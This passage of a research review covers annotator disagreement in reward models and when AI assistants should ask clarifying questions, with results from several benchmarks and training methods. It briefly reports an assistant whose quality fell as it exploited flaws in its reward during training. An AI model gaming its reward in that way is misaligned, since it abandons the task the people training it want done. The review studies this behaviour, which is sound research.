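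It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from a better estimate of the spread. Existing datasets rarely contain anchor labels from people, so Fang and colleagues generated these labels with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek-V4 as a judge. This gave the anchored models information from another strong model that the ordinary ones lacked, which alone could have raised their accuracy.

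The meaning of the spread also depends on where the anchors come from. The formula requires the share of people who would place an answer above each threshold, but the experiments used one model's score for each answer, split at two cutoffs. A spread learned from those labels partly reflects how much that model's scores vary between similar answers. Fang and colleagues' main evaluation measured accuracy and calibration, but not whether the predicted variance is higher for pairs of answers that people disagree about.

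### Opinions with several peaks

A bell curve has one peak, so it describes two opposed groups poorly. Suppose 60% of people would give the role-playing PostgreSQL answer 8 out of 10 and 40% would give it 2. The mean is 5.6 and the standard deviation is 2.9. A bell curve with those values puts about half its weight between 3 and 7, even though nobody would give a score in that range.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from image generation that can produce distributions of any shape. A language model first turns the request and answer into a list of numbers. A smaller network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. Repeating this with new noise, 32 times in the main tests, gives scores that can form one cluster or several.

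The model's scores were compared with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, 28% of the examples had ratings in separate clusters, although with only three to five annotators per answer, one unusual rating can create a cluster. The model's distributions were closer to the human ones than those of a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.80 against 1.03. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on that measure but worse on two others.

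The model produced several peaks more often when people disagreed:

| Human helpfulness ratings | Model's scores had several peaks |
|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The trend is real but only weakly useful for detecting disagreement, since the model also produced several peaks for more than a third of the answers on which people roughly agreed. Ratings were at least 2 points apart for 43% of the examples, and the figures imply that this rises to about 53% among examples where the model showed several peaks.

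These results come from a version trained on explicit ratings. Preference pairs contain no ratings, so the researchers invented target scores that put the chosen answer exactly 1 point above the rejected one. The flexible shape therefore doesn't solve the problem of scale, because the researchers assumed the distance between the scores.

Several reward functions can also represent separate groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of functions to match how annotators split between answers. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, functions with 60% of the total weight would score A higher. A developer could train one assistant on each function, then show users several answers or let them choose an assistant. Each function ranks answers consistently across requests, so the set can preserve which views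 go together, while a separate spread of scores for each answer would lose this information. But many different sets of functions can match the same anonymous votes, and Halpern and colleagues don't try to recover the real groups of annotators.

### What happens to assistants trained on these rewards

Assistants trained on distributional rewards have scored somewhat better in the few published tests. Fang and colleagues trained a small assistant, Llama 3.2 1B, with several reward models and scored its answers to 500 new requests with a separate, larger reward model. Training stayed stable with the anchored models. Quality soon fell with the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, as the assistant exploited flaws in the reward. The same happened with the unanchored mean-and-variance model, so predicting a variance was not enough to prevent the problem.

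Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant with their diffusion model as the reward. Its score on MT-Bench rose from 59.4 to 74.8, while versions trained with two ordinary reward models scored 73.6 and 71.5. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, its score rose from 1.0 to 2.0, while the other two versions scored 1.3 and 1.0.

Both studies used another model's scores to judge whether the assistant had improved, and neither reported how well its answers served people with minority preferences or how often it asked a clarifying question. A reward that penalises spread might favour such a question if most people found it acceptable, but it might equally favour a bland answer over one that many people love and some dislike. When Fang and colleagues used their reward model to choose the best of several answers, penalising spread raised the average quality score, but that score came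 from a single reward model and can't show which of these effects occurred.

### A spread without a reason

Even a perfectly measured spread would show only that people differ. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the same vote shares can have several causes. An even split could mean that everyone chooses at random, that half the annotators always prefer A and half always prefer B, or that everyone considers the answers tied and guesses because the form has no option for a tie.

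Asking the same people twice separates stable disagreement from other disagreement. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, the variance of annotators' stable preferences is twice the result of subtracting how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice from how often two different people disagree. If different people disagree half the time, the variance is 1 when nobody changes their mind and 0 when people also contradict themselves half the time. Letting people abstain then shows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from forced guesses. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and the repeat test assumes that remembering the first choice doesn't influence the second.

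Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable disagreement could still reflect people's values, their standards for rating or a hidden interpretation of the task. One annotator may always choose the terminal for the PostgreSQL request because that is how they read it, while another reads it as a request for role-play but finds such answers silly. Both vote the same way each time, but only the first disagreement would disappear if the user explained what they meant. For the same reason, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* doesn't treat its fitted noise level as a measure of annotators' noise.

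Zhang and colleagues' rating classifier predicted a high spread for several kinds of request. Of the 50 WildBench requests it ranked as most divisive, eight were underspecified, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and at least 21 fell into neither group. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever the predicted spread was this high would therefore ask about many requests whose meaning was already clear.

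*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a reward that keeps the content of the disagreement. Each ambiguous question in its training data has several valid answers, which can be the different answers annotators gave. The model lists possible interpretations with an answer to each, and earns more reward the more of the valid answers it covers. If a question has only one valid answer, extra interpretations lower the reward. This method requires annotators to write answers. Most preference datasets contain only votes and ratings of existing answers, which don't show what other interpretation an annotator had in mind.

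## When does disagreement mean that an assistant should ask?

An assistant should ask a clarifying question when the user's reply is likely to improve its answer enough to justify interrupting the user. Disagreement among annotators is only weak evidence of this, because it doesn't show how much worse the wrong answer would be or whether the user could resolve the matter.

### What a question is worth

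In decision theory, the expected improvement from learning something before acting is the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to assistants in four steps:

1. List what the user might have meant and give each meaning a probability.
2. For each possible answer, multiply its usefulness under each meaning by the probability of that meaning, and add up the results. The highest total is the value of answering now.
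3. For each reply the user might give to a question, update the probabilities and find the best answer again. The average, weighted by how likely each reply is, is the value of answering after asking.
4. Subtract the value of answering now and the cost of the question. If the result is above zero, ask.

Suppose 60% of the people who write "Pretend you are a postgresql server" want role-play and 40% want a terminal. The right kind of answer is worth 1 to the user, the wrong kind is worth 0, and having to answer a question first subtracts 0.1. Role-playing without asking yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. Asking first yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

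For another request, suppose 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, but an answer of the wrong length is worth 0.9. Giving the short answer now yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, while asking still yields 0.9, so the assistant should answer without asking.

Both requests have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so a measure of disagreement can't distinguish them, but the loss from a wrong guess differs. If that loss is the same for both groups of users, the assistant should ask when the minority's share times the loss is greater than the loss from asking. That product is 0.4 for the PostgreSQL request and 0.04 for the question of length. A minority of just over 10% justifies a question when a wrong answer is worthless, but no minority is large enough when a wrong answer loses the user only 0.1.

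Dong and colleagues describe their method as needing no tuning, but somebody still has to decide how useful each outcome is and how much to penalize each question. In their tests, they valued a correct medical diagnosis ten times as highly as a correct guess at an animal. Annotators' votes provide neither number, although a dissenter who marks an answer "significantly better" at least indicates a larger loss than one who marks it "slightly better".

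Ignoring the loss leads to extra questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared its own value-based method, REVOIR, with methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini and simulated users, the uncertainty-based methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

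### Covering both readings or waiting for a correction

Besides asking or guessing, an assistant can give an answer that covers every possibility. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) studied situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list only the soft drinks, list everything or ask what the customer is in the mood for. In their model, a partial list is worth 1 if it matches what the customer wants and 0 if it doesn't, while the full list is always worth 1 minus a penalty for its length.

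The choices of 125 participants fitted this reasoning. When they couldn't tell what the customer wanted, they gave the full list more often with four options and asked more often with eight. For the PostgreSQL request, if covering both interpretations lowers the answer's value by 0.05 because the user has more to read, the fuller answer is worth 0.95, which is more than asking a question.

In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to act or to ask after being told, for example, to fetch a pot from "the cabinet". Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was more than one way to follow the instruction, but hardly changed as uncertainty grew further. They rose only slightly when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door. People therefore considered the stakes, but less than the formula would suggest.

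The user may also be able to correct a wrong guess. Suppose having to make a correction reduces the value of the response by 0.2, twice as much as having to answer a question. Guessing role-play then yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than asking, because only 40% of users have to make a correction, while everyone would have to answer the question. Asking is better only if a correction reduces the value by more than 0.25.

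Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether assistants take into account that users can correct an answer. When simulated users could do so, the REVOIR method asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with the other methods.

Corrections are less useful when the user can't easily spot the mistake or when the assistant has already done something irreversible, such as deleting files. They can also come late. In one of the building dialogues in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, a builder didn't ask what "the same thing" meant and later found that much of the work had to be mirrored.

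### Which disagreements a user can settle

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a test for whether a question is worth asking. A reply has no positive value if it wouldn't change what the system believes, what it is permitted to do or how good its options are. The table applies this test to the causes of annotator disagreement.

| Why annotators disagreed | Can the user settle it? | Sensible response |
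|---|---|---|
| They read the request differently | Yes | Ask, or cover both readings if that is short |
| They like different lengths, formats or tones | Yes, but the gain is often small | Answer, and adjust if the user objects |
| Several answers are equally right | There is nothing to settle | Give any of them |
| Someone missed an error in an answer | No | Check the answer |
| Someone misread the instructions or clicked carelessly | No | Label the item again |
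| The guidelines were unclear | No | Rewrite the guidelines |
| They differ over whether the request is safe | Usually not | Apply the developer's policy |

The best evidence that settling what a sentence means removes disagreement is Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which the same nine people agreed far more once the sentence had only one meaning. No comparable experiment shows what happens to disagreements about taste, but a user is plainly the authority on what they like. Asking about taste can also be worthwhile over several requests. Suppose guessing the wrong length causes an average loss of 0.04 per request, and asking causes a single loss of 0.1. By the third request, asking has resulted in a smaller total loss, provided the user's preference stays the same.

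A user can't settle a disagreement that comes from how annotators work. Jayaweera and Dorr describe some annotators who decide that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words, and others who pay attention to finer differences in meaning. If a habit like this caused a split in preference votes, asking the user wouldn't resolve it.

Disputes over safety are harder to classify. Annotators who disagree about whether an assistant should list ways to physically discipline a pet understand the request in the same way, so clarifying it wouldn't settle the dispute. Sometimes the right response depends on a missing fact, such as whether a locked account belongs to the person who wants to get into it. The assistant can ask, but a user who wants help has a reason to give whichever answer will get it, so the answer is weak evidence unless the assistant can check it.

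A rough calculation shows why the decision to ask should depend on the cause of the disagreement. Underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Suppose a question adds 0.4 in value for those requests and 0.04 for the rest, and that asking always subtracts 0.1. Asking whenever annotators split would gain 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.1 = 0.012 per request. Asking only about the underspecified requests would gain 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, five times as much, with a fifth of the questions.

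### Annotators are not the user

The person who wrote a request usually knows what they meant. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) describes each request as having a probability distribution over the interpretations that users intend. Annotators' votes can only estimate how outsiders interpret the request, and the two distributions may be very different.

Suppose 95% of the people who send the PostgreSQL request want a terminal, but annotators who rarely use databases split 60 to 40 in favour of role-play. An assistant that relied on this split would ask, which yields 0.9. Opening a terminal straight away would yield 0.95, and following the annotators' majority would yield only 0.05. Annotators may also all make the same guess about a request that users mean in different ways, and the assistant could then fail to ask when it should.

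Evidence from users themselves avoids this problem. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (2021) used the logs of a conversational assistant. A model estimated whether each user was satisfied, based on the request, the response and what the user said next. If a request was ambiguous and the user seemed unsatisfied, the researchers labelled it as needing a clarifying question. These labels are rough, because a user can be unhappy for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity, or satisfied with an answer to the wrong question.

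### Two answers can share one reading

Annotators who compare answers can reveal an ambiguity only if the answers follow different readings. Suppose a model treats the PostgreSQL request as role-play 90% of the time. Two answers sampled from it will follow different readings in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. In the other 82%, the votes can't reveal the ambiguity.

Models tend to settle on one reading. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. When a question was incomplete, the models they tested almost never asked for the missing detail and overwhelmingly picked an interpretation and answered. Measures of the models' uncertainty were also lower for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions, so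 the models appeared confident despite the ambiguity.

Having annotators write their own answers reveals more ambiguity, but not all of it. NQ-Open is a dataset of real Google queries for which up to five annotators found answers in Wikipedia. They gave more than one distinct answer to about 42% of the questions in the development set, though some answers differed only in formatting. AmbigQA later had annotators look specifically for ambiguity in a subset of these queries. They judged about 56% to be ambiguous and found 2.6 times as many answers to the ambiguous ones.

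### Crediting a question with the answers it leads to

The work that comes closest to connecting annotator disagreement with the decision to ask is *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Its authors, Zhang, Knox and Choi, use annotators' different answers to stand in for users who meant different things. A question about "football", for example, may be about either of two sports. The method has four steps:

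1. For each distinct answer that annotators gave, create one simulated user who expects that answer.
2. Have the assistant propose several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have each simulated user reply to each question, and have the assistant give its final answer.
4. Score each proposal by the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

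When users expect two different answers, a direct answer can satisfy only half of them, while a good question can lead to the right answer for each user. The scores then become preference pairs for training the assistant.

The table shows results for assistants trained from Llama 3 8B. F1 is out of 100 and falls when the assistant misses an expected answer or gives a wrong one.

| Assistant | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Unambiguous questions |
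|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 24.8 | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 30.9 | 26.7 | 36.2 |
| Always asks, trained on later answers | 36.5 | 31.7 | 42.9 |

The reward model in the middle row was trained on preferences about single turns. Judging questions by what happened next produced better questions, and the same was true for two other base models.

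The method was less successful at teaching an assistant when to ask. A Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of questions directly and had an F1 score of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate model trained to predict when to ask matched the labels more often (59.0%), but using its decisions gave a slightly lower F1 of 23.9. Finding ambiguous requests is therefore a different task from finding requests where asking helps, partly because the assistant must be able to use the reply.

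The method also leaves out two quantities in the value-of-information formula. It counts each distinct answer as one user, however many annotators gave it, so a reading that 1% of people intend counts as much as one that 99% intend. It also penalizes asking a question only when there is a tie. Under these rules, an assistant may learn to ask about readings that hardly anyone intends.

Some of the gain may come from the simulation. The simulated users know the answer they expect, and their replies could hint at it even though the researchers removed any that contained it. Such hints might help explain why asking improved results even on unambiguous questions. The researchers' explanation is that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general.

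Human disagreement may not have been necessary. The researchers also taught the assistant to write questions using sets of possible answers sampled repeatedly from a language model, instead of human answers. This worked slightly better than using human answers for all three base models, though combining both sources worked best.

### Copying people's decisions to ask

Another approach is to learn when to ask from when people ask. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, tested this with a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and the other tries to draw it. They trained a small model to draw the scene and let it ask how big an object should be. The table shows how often it then drew objects at the right size.

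| When the model asked about size | Right size |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% |
| Where human players had asked about size | 77.3% |
| Where a second model, trained on human decisions, predicted a question | 80.1% |
| When its own uncertainty about size was very high | 82.4% |
| When its own uncertainty passed a much lower threshold | 87.3% |

The model with the lowest threshold asked about 3.5 questions per conversation, which explains some of its advantage. But the model that asked only when very uncertain averaged about one question and was still more accurate than the version that imitated people, which asked at most 1.5. The version that imitated people did about as well as one that asked at random moments.

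People did not consistently ask for missing details. In 2,274 conversations, the first instruction mentioned an object without giving its size. The person drawing asked a question 23% of the time, but only 27% of those questions were about size, so they asked for the size in about 6% of cases. Some may have expected to learn it later or been willing to take a risk. The model's uncertainty also poorly predicted when people asked, with an average precision of 0.188 compared with 0.142 for random guesses.

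These results show that people and models can be unsure about different things. A question is useful if it gives the assistant information it lacks, which may not be what confused the annotators. The results don't show that annotator disagreement is a bad signal, because only one person decided whether to ask in each conversation, and nobody compared how several people understood the same instruction.

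### Separating an unclear request from a model's ignorance

A model's uncertainty has several causes too, and asking the user addresses only some of them. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the part that comes from an unclear request. They have a language model write several clarifications of the request, then have a model answer under each one. The total uncertainty is the sum of two parts:

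H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average of H(Y | X, C)

Here X is the request, Y is the answer, C is a clarification and H is entropy. The term I(Y; C | X) measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model receives. The average measures the model's remaining uncertainty after a clarification.

Suppose a model's answers to a question split 60 to 40, which is an entropy of 0.97 bits. If one clarification of the question always leads to the first answer and another always leads to the second, all 0.97 bits come from the ambiguity, and the user can resolve it. If the answers still split 60 to 40 under every clarification, none of the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity. The model probably doesn't know the answer, and should look it up instead of asking the user what they meant.

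On 200 questions from AmbigQA, this measure identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.72. Methods that didn't use clarifications scored between 0.54 and 0.55, little better than chance. The measure's score rose to 0.90 when it used the dataset's human-written clarifications, so the main difficulty was thinking of the right readings. Models of that time were weak at this. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 reword ambiguous sentences to show each meaning, crowdworkers judged only 32% of its rewordings correct, compared with about 90% of the linguists'. Newer models are probably better, but an assistant that misses a reading will still underestimate the value of asking.

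Goloburda and colleagues identify a third source of uncertainty, prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. They match each source to an action. If the assistant lacks knowledge, it should look up the answer or decline. If there are several right answers, it can give any of them. If the request is ambiguous, it should ask for clarification.

One study tested 16 common measures of uncertainty and found that all became less reliable at identifying bad answers when the questions weren't limited to those with one right answer. If a user asks for the name of a desert animal and ten answers are equally good, a model may give each a probability of only 10%, so its uncertainty score is high even though any of them would be fine. When a request is ambiguous, the model may settle on one reading, and its score is low. An assistant that asked for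 clarification whenever the score was high might therefore ask needlessly about the desert animal and guess at the ambiguous request. The study didn't include reasoning models, and its ambiguous questions were impossible to answer as written, unlike many ordinary underspecified requests.

### Disagreement itself as a trigger

As of early December 2026, no study seems to have tested whether disagreement among human annotators can be used to decide when an assistant should ask. The closest study, *CLAIM*, uses disagreement among models. Five language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the entropy is at least 0.45, the request counts as a candidate for clarification. With natural logarithms, a 4 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.50, so one dissenting model is enough to make a request a candidate.

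CLAIM combines this signal with another model's judgment of whether the request lacks essential information. If the two conflict, a further model decides. The researchers found that models sometimes gave different answers to a request that was answerable under reasonable assumptions, and sometimes gave the same answer to one that lacked something essential.

A single model then learns from the resulting labels when to ask. On CLAMBER, a general benchmark for clarification, the model decided correctly 62.0% of the time when trained on the combined labels, compared with 48.6% when trained on the entropy signal alone and 51.4% when trained on the judgement alone. Two ordinary 8-billion-parameter models with no special training scored 53% and 55%, so disagreement among models was not a useful trigger by itself on this benchmark. The entropy signal alone did better on a different test set, scoring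 74.6%, compared with 79.6% for the combined labels.

Disagreement among models can also send an item to a human annotator instead of prompting a question to the user. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) had several models rate the clarifying questions that a search engine shows its users, and a person reviewed the rating when the models disagreed or their confidence was low. This reduced human work by 24% to 45% without much loss of quality, but the reviewer could only correct the label and couldn't say what the person searching had meant.

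Zhang, Knox and Choi use differences between human answers only to train the assistant, and they discard how many annotators gave each answer. A direct test would start with requests on which several annotators had already voted and have the assistant ask clarifying questions about those with the widest splits. It would then measure whether the people who wrote the requests got better answers than if the assistant had asked about the same number of requests chosen at random.

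## How well do assistants now decide when to ask?

The best assistants of late 2026 find most of the details missing from a task when told in their instructions that a person is available to answer. Other recent models asked a question in only about a seventh of their runs when nothing invited them to. New training methods improve both the decision to ask and the questions themselves, though mostly in tests with simulated users. None of this work records how much people disagreed about what a request meant, so it can't show whether assistants ask more often when people disagree more.

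### Finding details that somebody removed

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents (assistants that carry out tasks with software tools) notice gaps while they work. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Trained annotators took tasks that leading models could already solve and added three to five "blockers" to each. A blocker is a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction. For example, one database task refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

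The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, played by another language model. The colleague gives the missing detail if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

- precision P = the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker
- recall R = the share of blockers that the agent asks about
- Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

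An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Most of the gaps appear only after work begins. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Annotators who compare two answers usually see only the task description too, so their disagreement would not reveal gaps that appear later.

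On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in spring 2026, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. By early December, the benchmark's ranking listed Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The ranking doesn't name its measure, but it is probably the same success rate. The test conditions may have changed, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking but scored 24% in the paper. Even so, the best score in the ranking is now about twice that of Opus 4.6.

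These scores suggest that the best agents now ask most of the necessary questions, because models almost never solved the tasks without asking. The scores don't show how many needless questions the agents also asked. Every task contains at least three gaps, and agents are instructed to consult the colleague when they can't resolve something, so HiL-Bench never tests whether an agent avoids asking questions when a request is complete.

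### When nothing invites a question

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a less helpful setting. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location.

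Five models from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. An agent succeeded if it finished the task without breaking any rule in the complete version.

| What was unclear | Runs with a question | Success | Estimated success with answers |
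|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. When a goal is ambiguous, as in the PostgreSQL request, the agent still has something plausible to do, and most agents did it without asking.

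Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. For each run with a question, the researchers substituted the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version. This generously assumes that the user's reply would supply everything missing. Even so, success is less than half of what agents achieved with complete information, mainly because agents asked no question in most runs.

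The 0% result for missing rules is weak evidence of how well agents judge when to ask. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbids opening private profiles, while the version with missing rules tells the agent to use any material that seems useful, so the agent has no reason to suspect a ban and ask about it.

How often a model asks depends partly on the harness, the software around it. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Differences in setup may also explain some of the contrast with HiL-Bench, whose instructions mention a helpful colleague, though the two benchmarks also tested different models and tasks.

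### Asking about the wrong detail

An agent can ask several sensible questions and still miss the one that matters. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asking but Missing*, using questions about tables of data, such as which districts had the most withdrawals. "Most" could mean the number of withdrawals or the total amount. Twelve models first listed everything they considered unclear and asked about it. They then received answers based on a reference program and wrote their own program.

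The answers made all twelve models more accurate, but many errors remained. In four models that the researchers examined closely, the largest share of those errors came from decisions that no question had covered, even though the instructions included a checklist of five kinds of decision to inspect.

Some of these decisions would be hard for anyone to notice. In an earlier comparison of models' programs with the reference programs, 39% of 2,730 differences concerned choices for which the input contained no clue. Among differences in how the programs handled special cases, such as missing values, the share was 81%. The reference program also determines what counts as a missed question, and another analyst might have made some of its choices differently.

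### How quickly an answer loses its value

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of an answer matters. They gave agents 84 tasks with a detail removed, then supplied the detail at a fixed point in a message that looked like an afterthought from the user. The agents couldn't ask, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that the detail was missing.

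For two of the three benchmarks, the table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The percentages in the headings show how far through the task the agent was when it received the detail.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
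| Short tool tasks, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the short tool tasks, learning the goal 30% of the way through brought only about a quarter of the benefit of learning it at 10%. In code repair, an answer near the end still brought more than half the benefit of an early one when the goal was missing, and about a third when the input was missing. Only the short tool tasks might support the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row of results is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

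According to Gulati and colleagues, a user's answer loses value as more of the agent's work comes to depend on the missing detail. If 60% of the agent's actions so far rest on a wrong guess and can't be undone, the answer keeps at most 40% of its original value. This limits how well an agent can do by guessing and waiting for the user to correct it.

In a separate test, three models could ask questions at any point during 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through a session and Claude's 50%. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every session was missing a detail, so asking in 52% of them isn't necessarily too often. All three models are about a year old.

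### Rewarding a question for what its answer adds

Telling a model to ask questions isn't enough to teach it when to ask. In the CIGAsk study, Li and colleagues made an untrained 7-billion-parameter model ask a question before every answer about financial tables. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones (F1, from 0 to 1) fell from 0.31 to 0.18. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked a question for 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones.

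CIGAsk trains the decision to ask and the content of the question with separate rewards:

1. The assistant receives a request and can put up to three questions to a simulated user who knows what the request meant. It then gives an answer.
2. For each question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. The reward is 0.3 × ln(probability with the reply / probability without it), where the logarithm can't go below −0.5 or above 2.
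3. At the end, the assistant receives a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous and whether the assistant asked.
4. The F1 of the final answer counts as a further reward.
5. The training compares five attempts at the same request and makes the better ones more likely.

Suppose a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the question earns 0.42. If the assistant only asks for "more context" and the reply leaves the probability at 0.2, the question earns nothing. The copy stays frozen so that the reward doesn't shift as the model changes. When the model in training scored its own questions, its F1 reached 0.61, compared with 0.80 when the frozen copy scored them.

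The bonus in the third step depends on which of four cases applies:

| Dataset's label | Assistant asks | Assistant doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If p is the probability that a request is labeled "ambiguous", asking earns 0.3 × (2p − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3 × p, so asking is better whenever p is above one third. The bonus therefore pushes the assistant to ask about some requests that are more likely clear than ambiguous.

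The results on the financial tables reflect this. The table compares versions trained with and without each reward.

| Training rewards, besides a correct answer | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Value of the reply only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The ambiguity bonus mostly determines how often the assistant asks, and the reward for the reply makes the questions more useful. But only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the full version would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of the requests it asked about would already be clear.

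The reward that Trinh and colleagues used to train a 32-billion-parameter model similarly encourages asking. A question adds 0.3 if it finds a blocker and subtracts 0.1 if it doesn't, and the agent also receives a final reward equal to the share of blockers it found. With four blockers, a question raises the expected reward if its chance of finding a new one is above about 15%. Training improved both precision and recall on held-out tasks, and some of the gain carried over between software engineering and database queries.

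### Comparing a question with no question

CIGAsk needs someone to label each request as ambiguous or clear. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *CLEAT* by checking whether asking leads to a better result. They run the assistant several times after a particular question and several times without it, starting from the same point in a conversation and with the same hidden user goal. The assistant may still ask questions of its own in the runs without it. The value of the question is the average score with it minus the average score without it.

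If the assistant succeeds 75% of the time with the question and 70% without it, the question is worth 0.05, however much the reply reveals about the user. Huang and colleagues give the example of two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but can't help the assistant choose between them, while asking about a deadline can help.

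A small model learns to predict these values, and the assistant asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The assistant also learns from the same runs. As it improves, it may need fewer questions or use the replies better, so the researchers keep remeasuring the values during training.

CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, compared with more than a dozen other methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Its lead was clear in travel planning (63.7% against 50.5% for the next best) and in recognising underspecified instructions (84.0% against 77.5%). The lead was about a point in several other settings, which is within the variation between training runs. On one test of requests with missing information, the assistant resolved every missing point in only 35% of the tasks.

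The researchers also tried choosing training questions by how much they would reveal about the user's goal. In two of six settings, this gave worse results than no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns the assistant needed for the task. CLEAT counts the user's time only where a benchmark includes a penalty for it. On other benchmarks, a question that helps very slightly still passes the test.

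### Users who run out of patience

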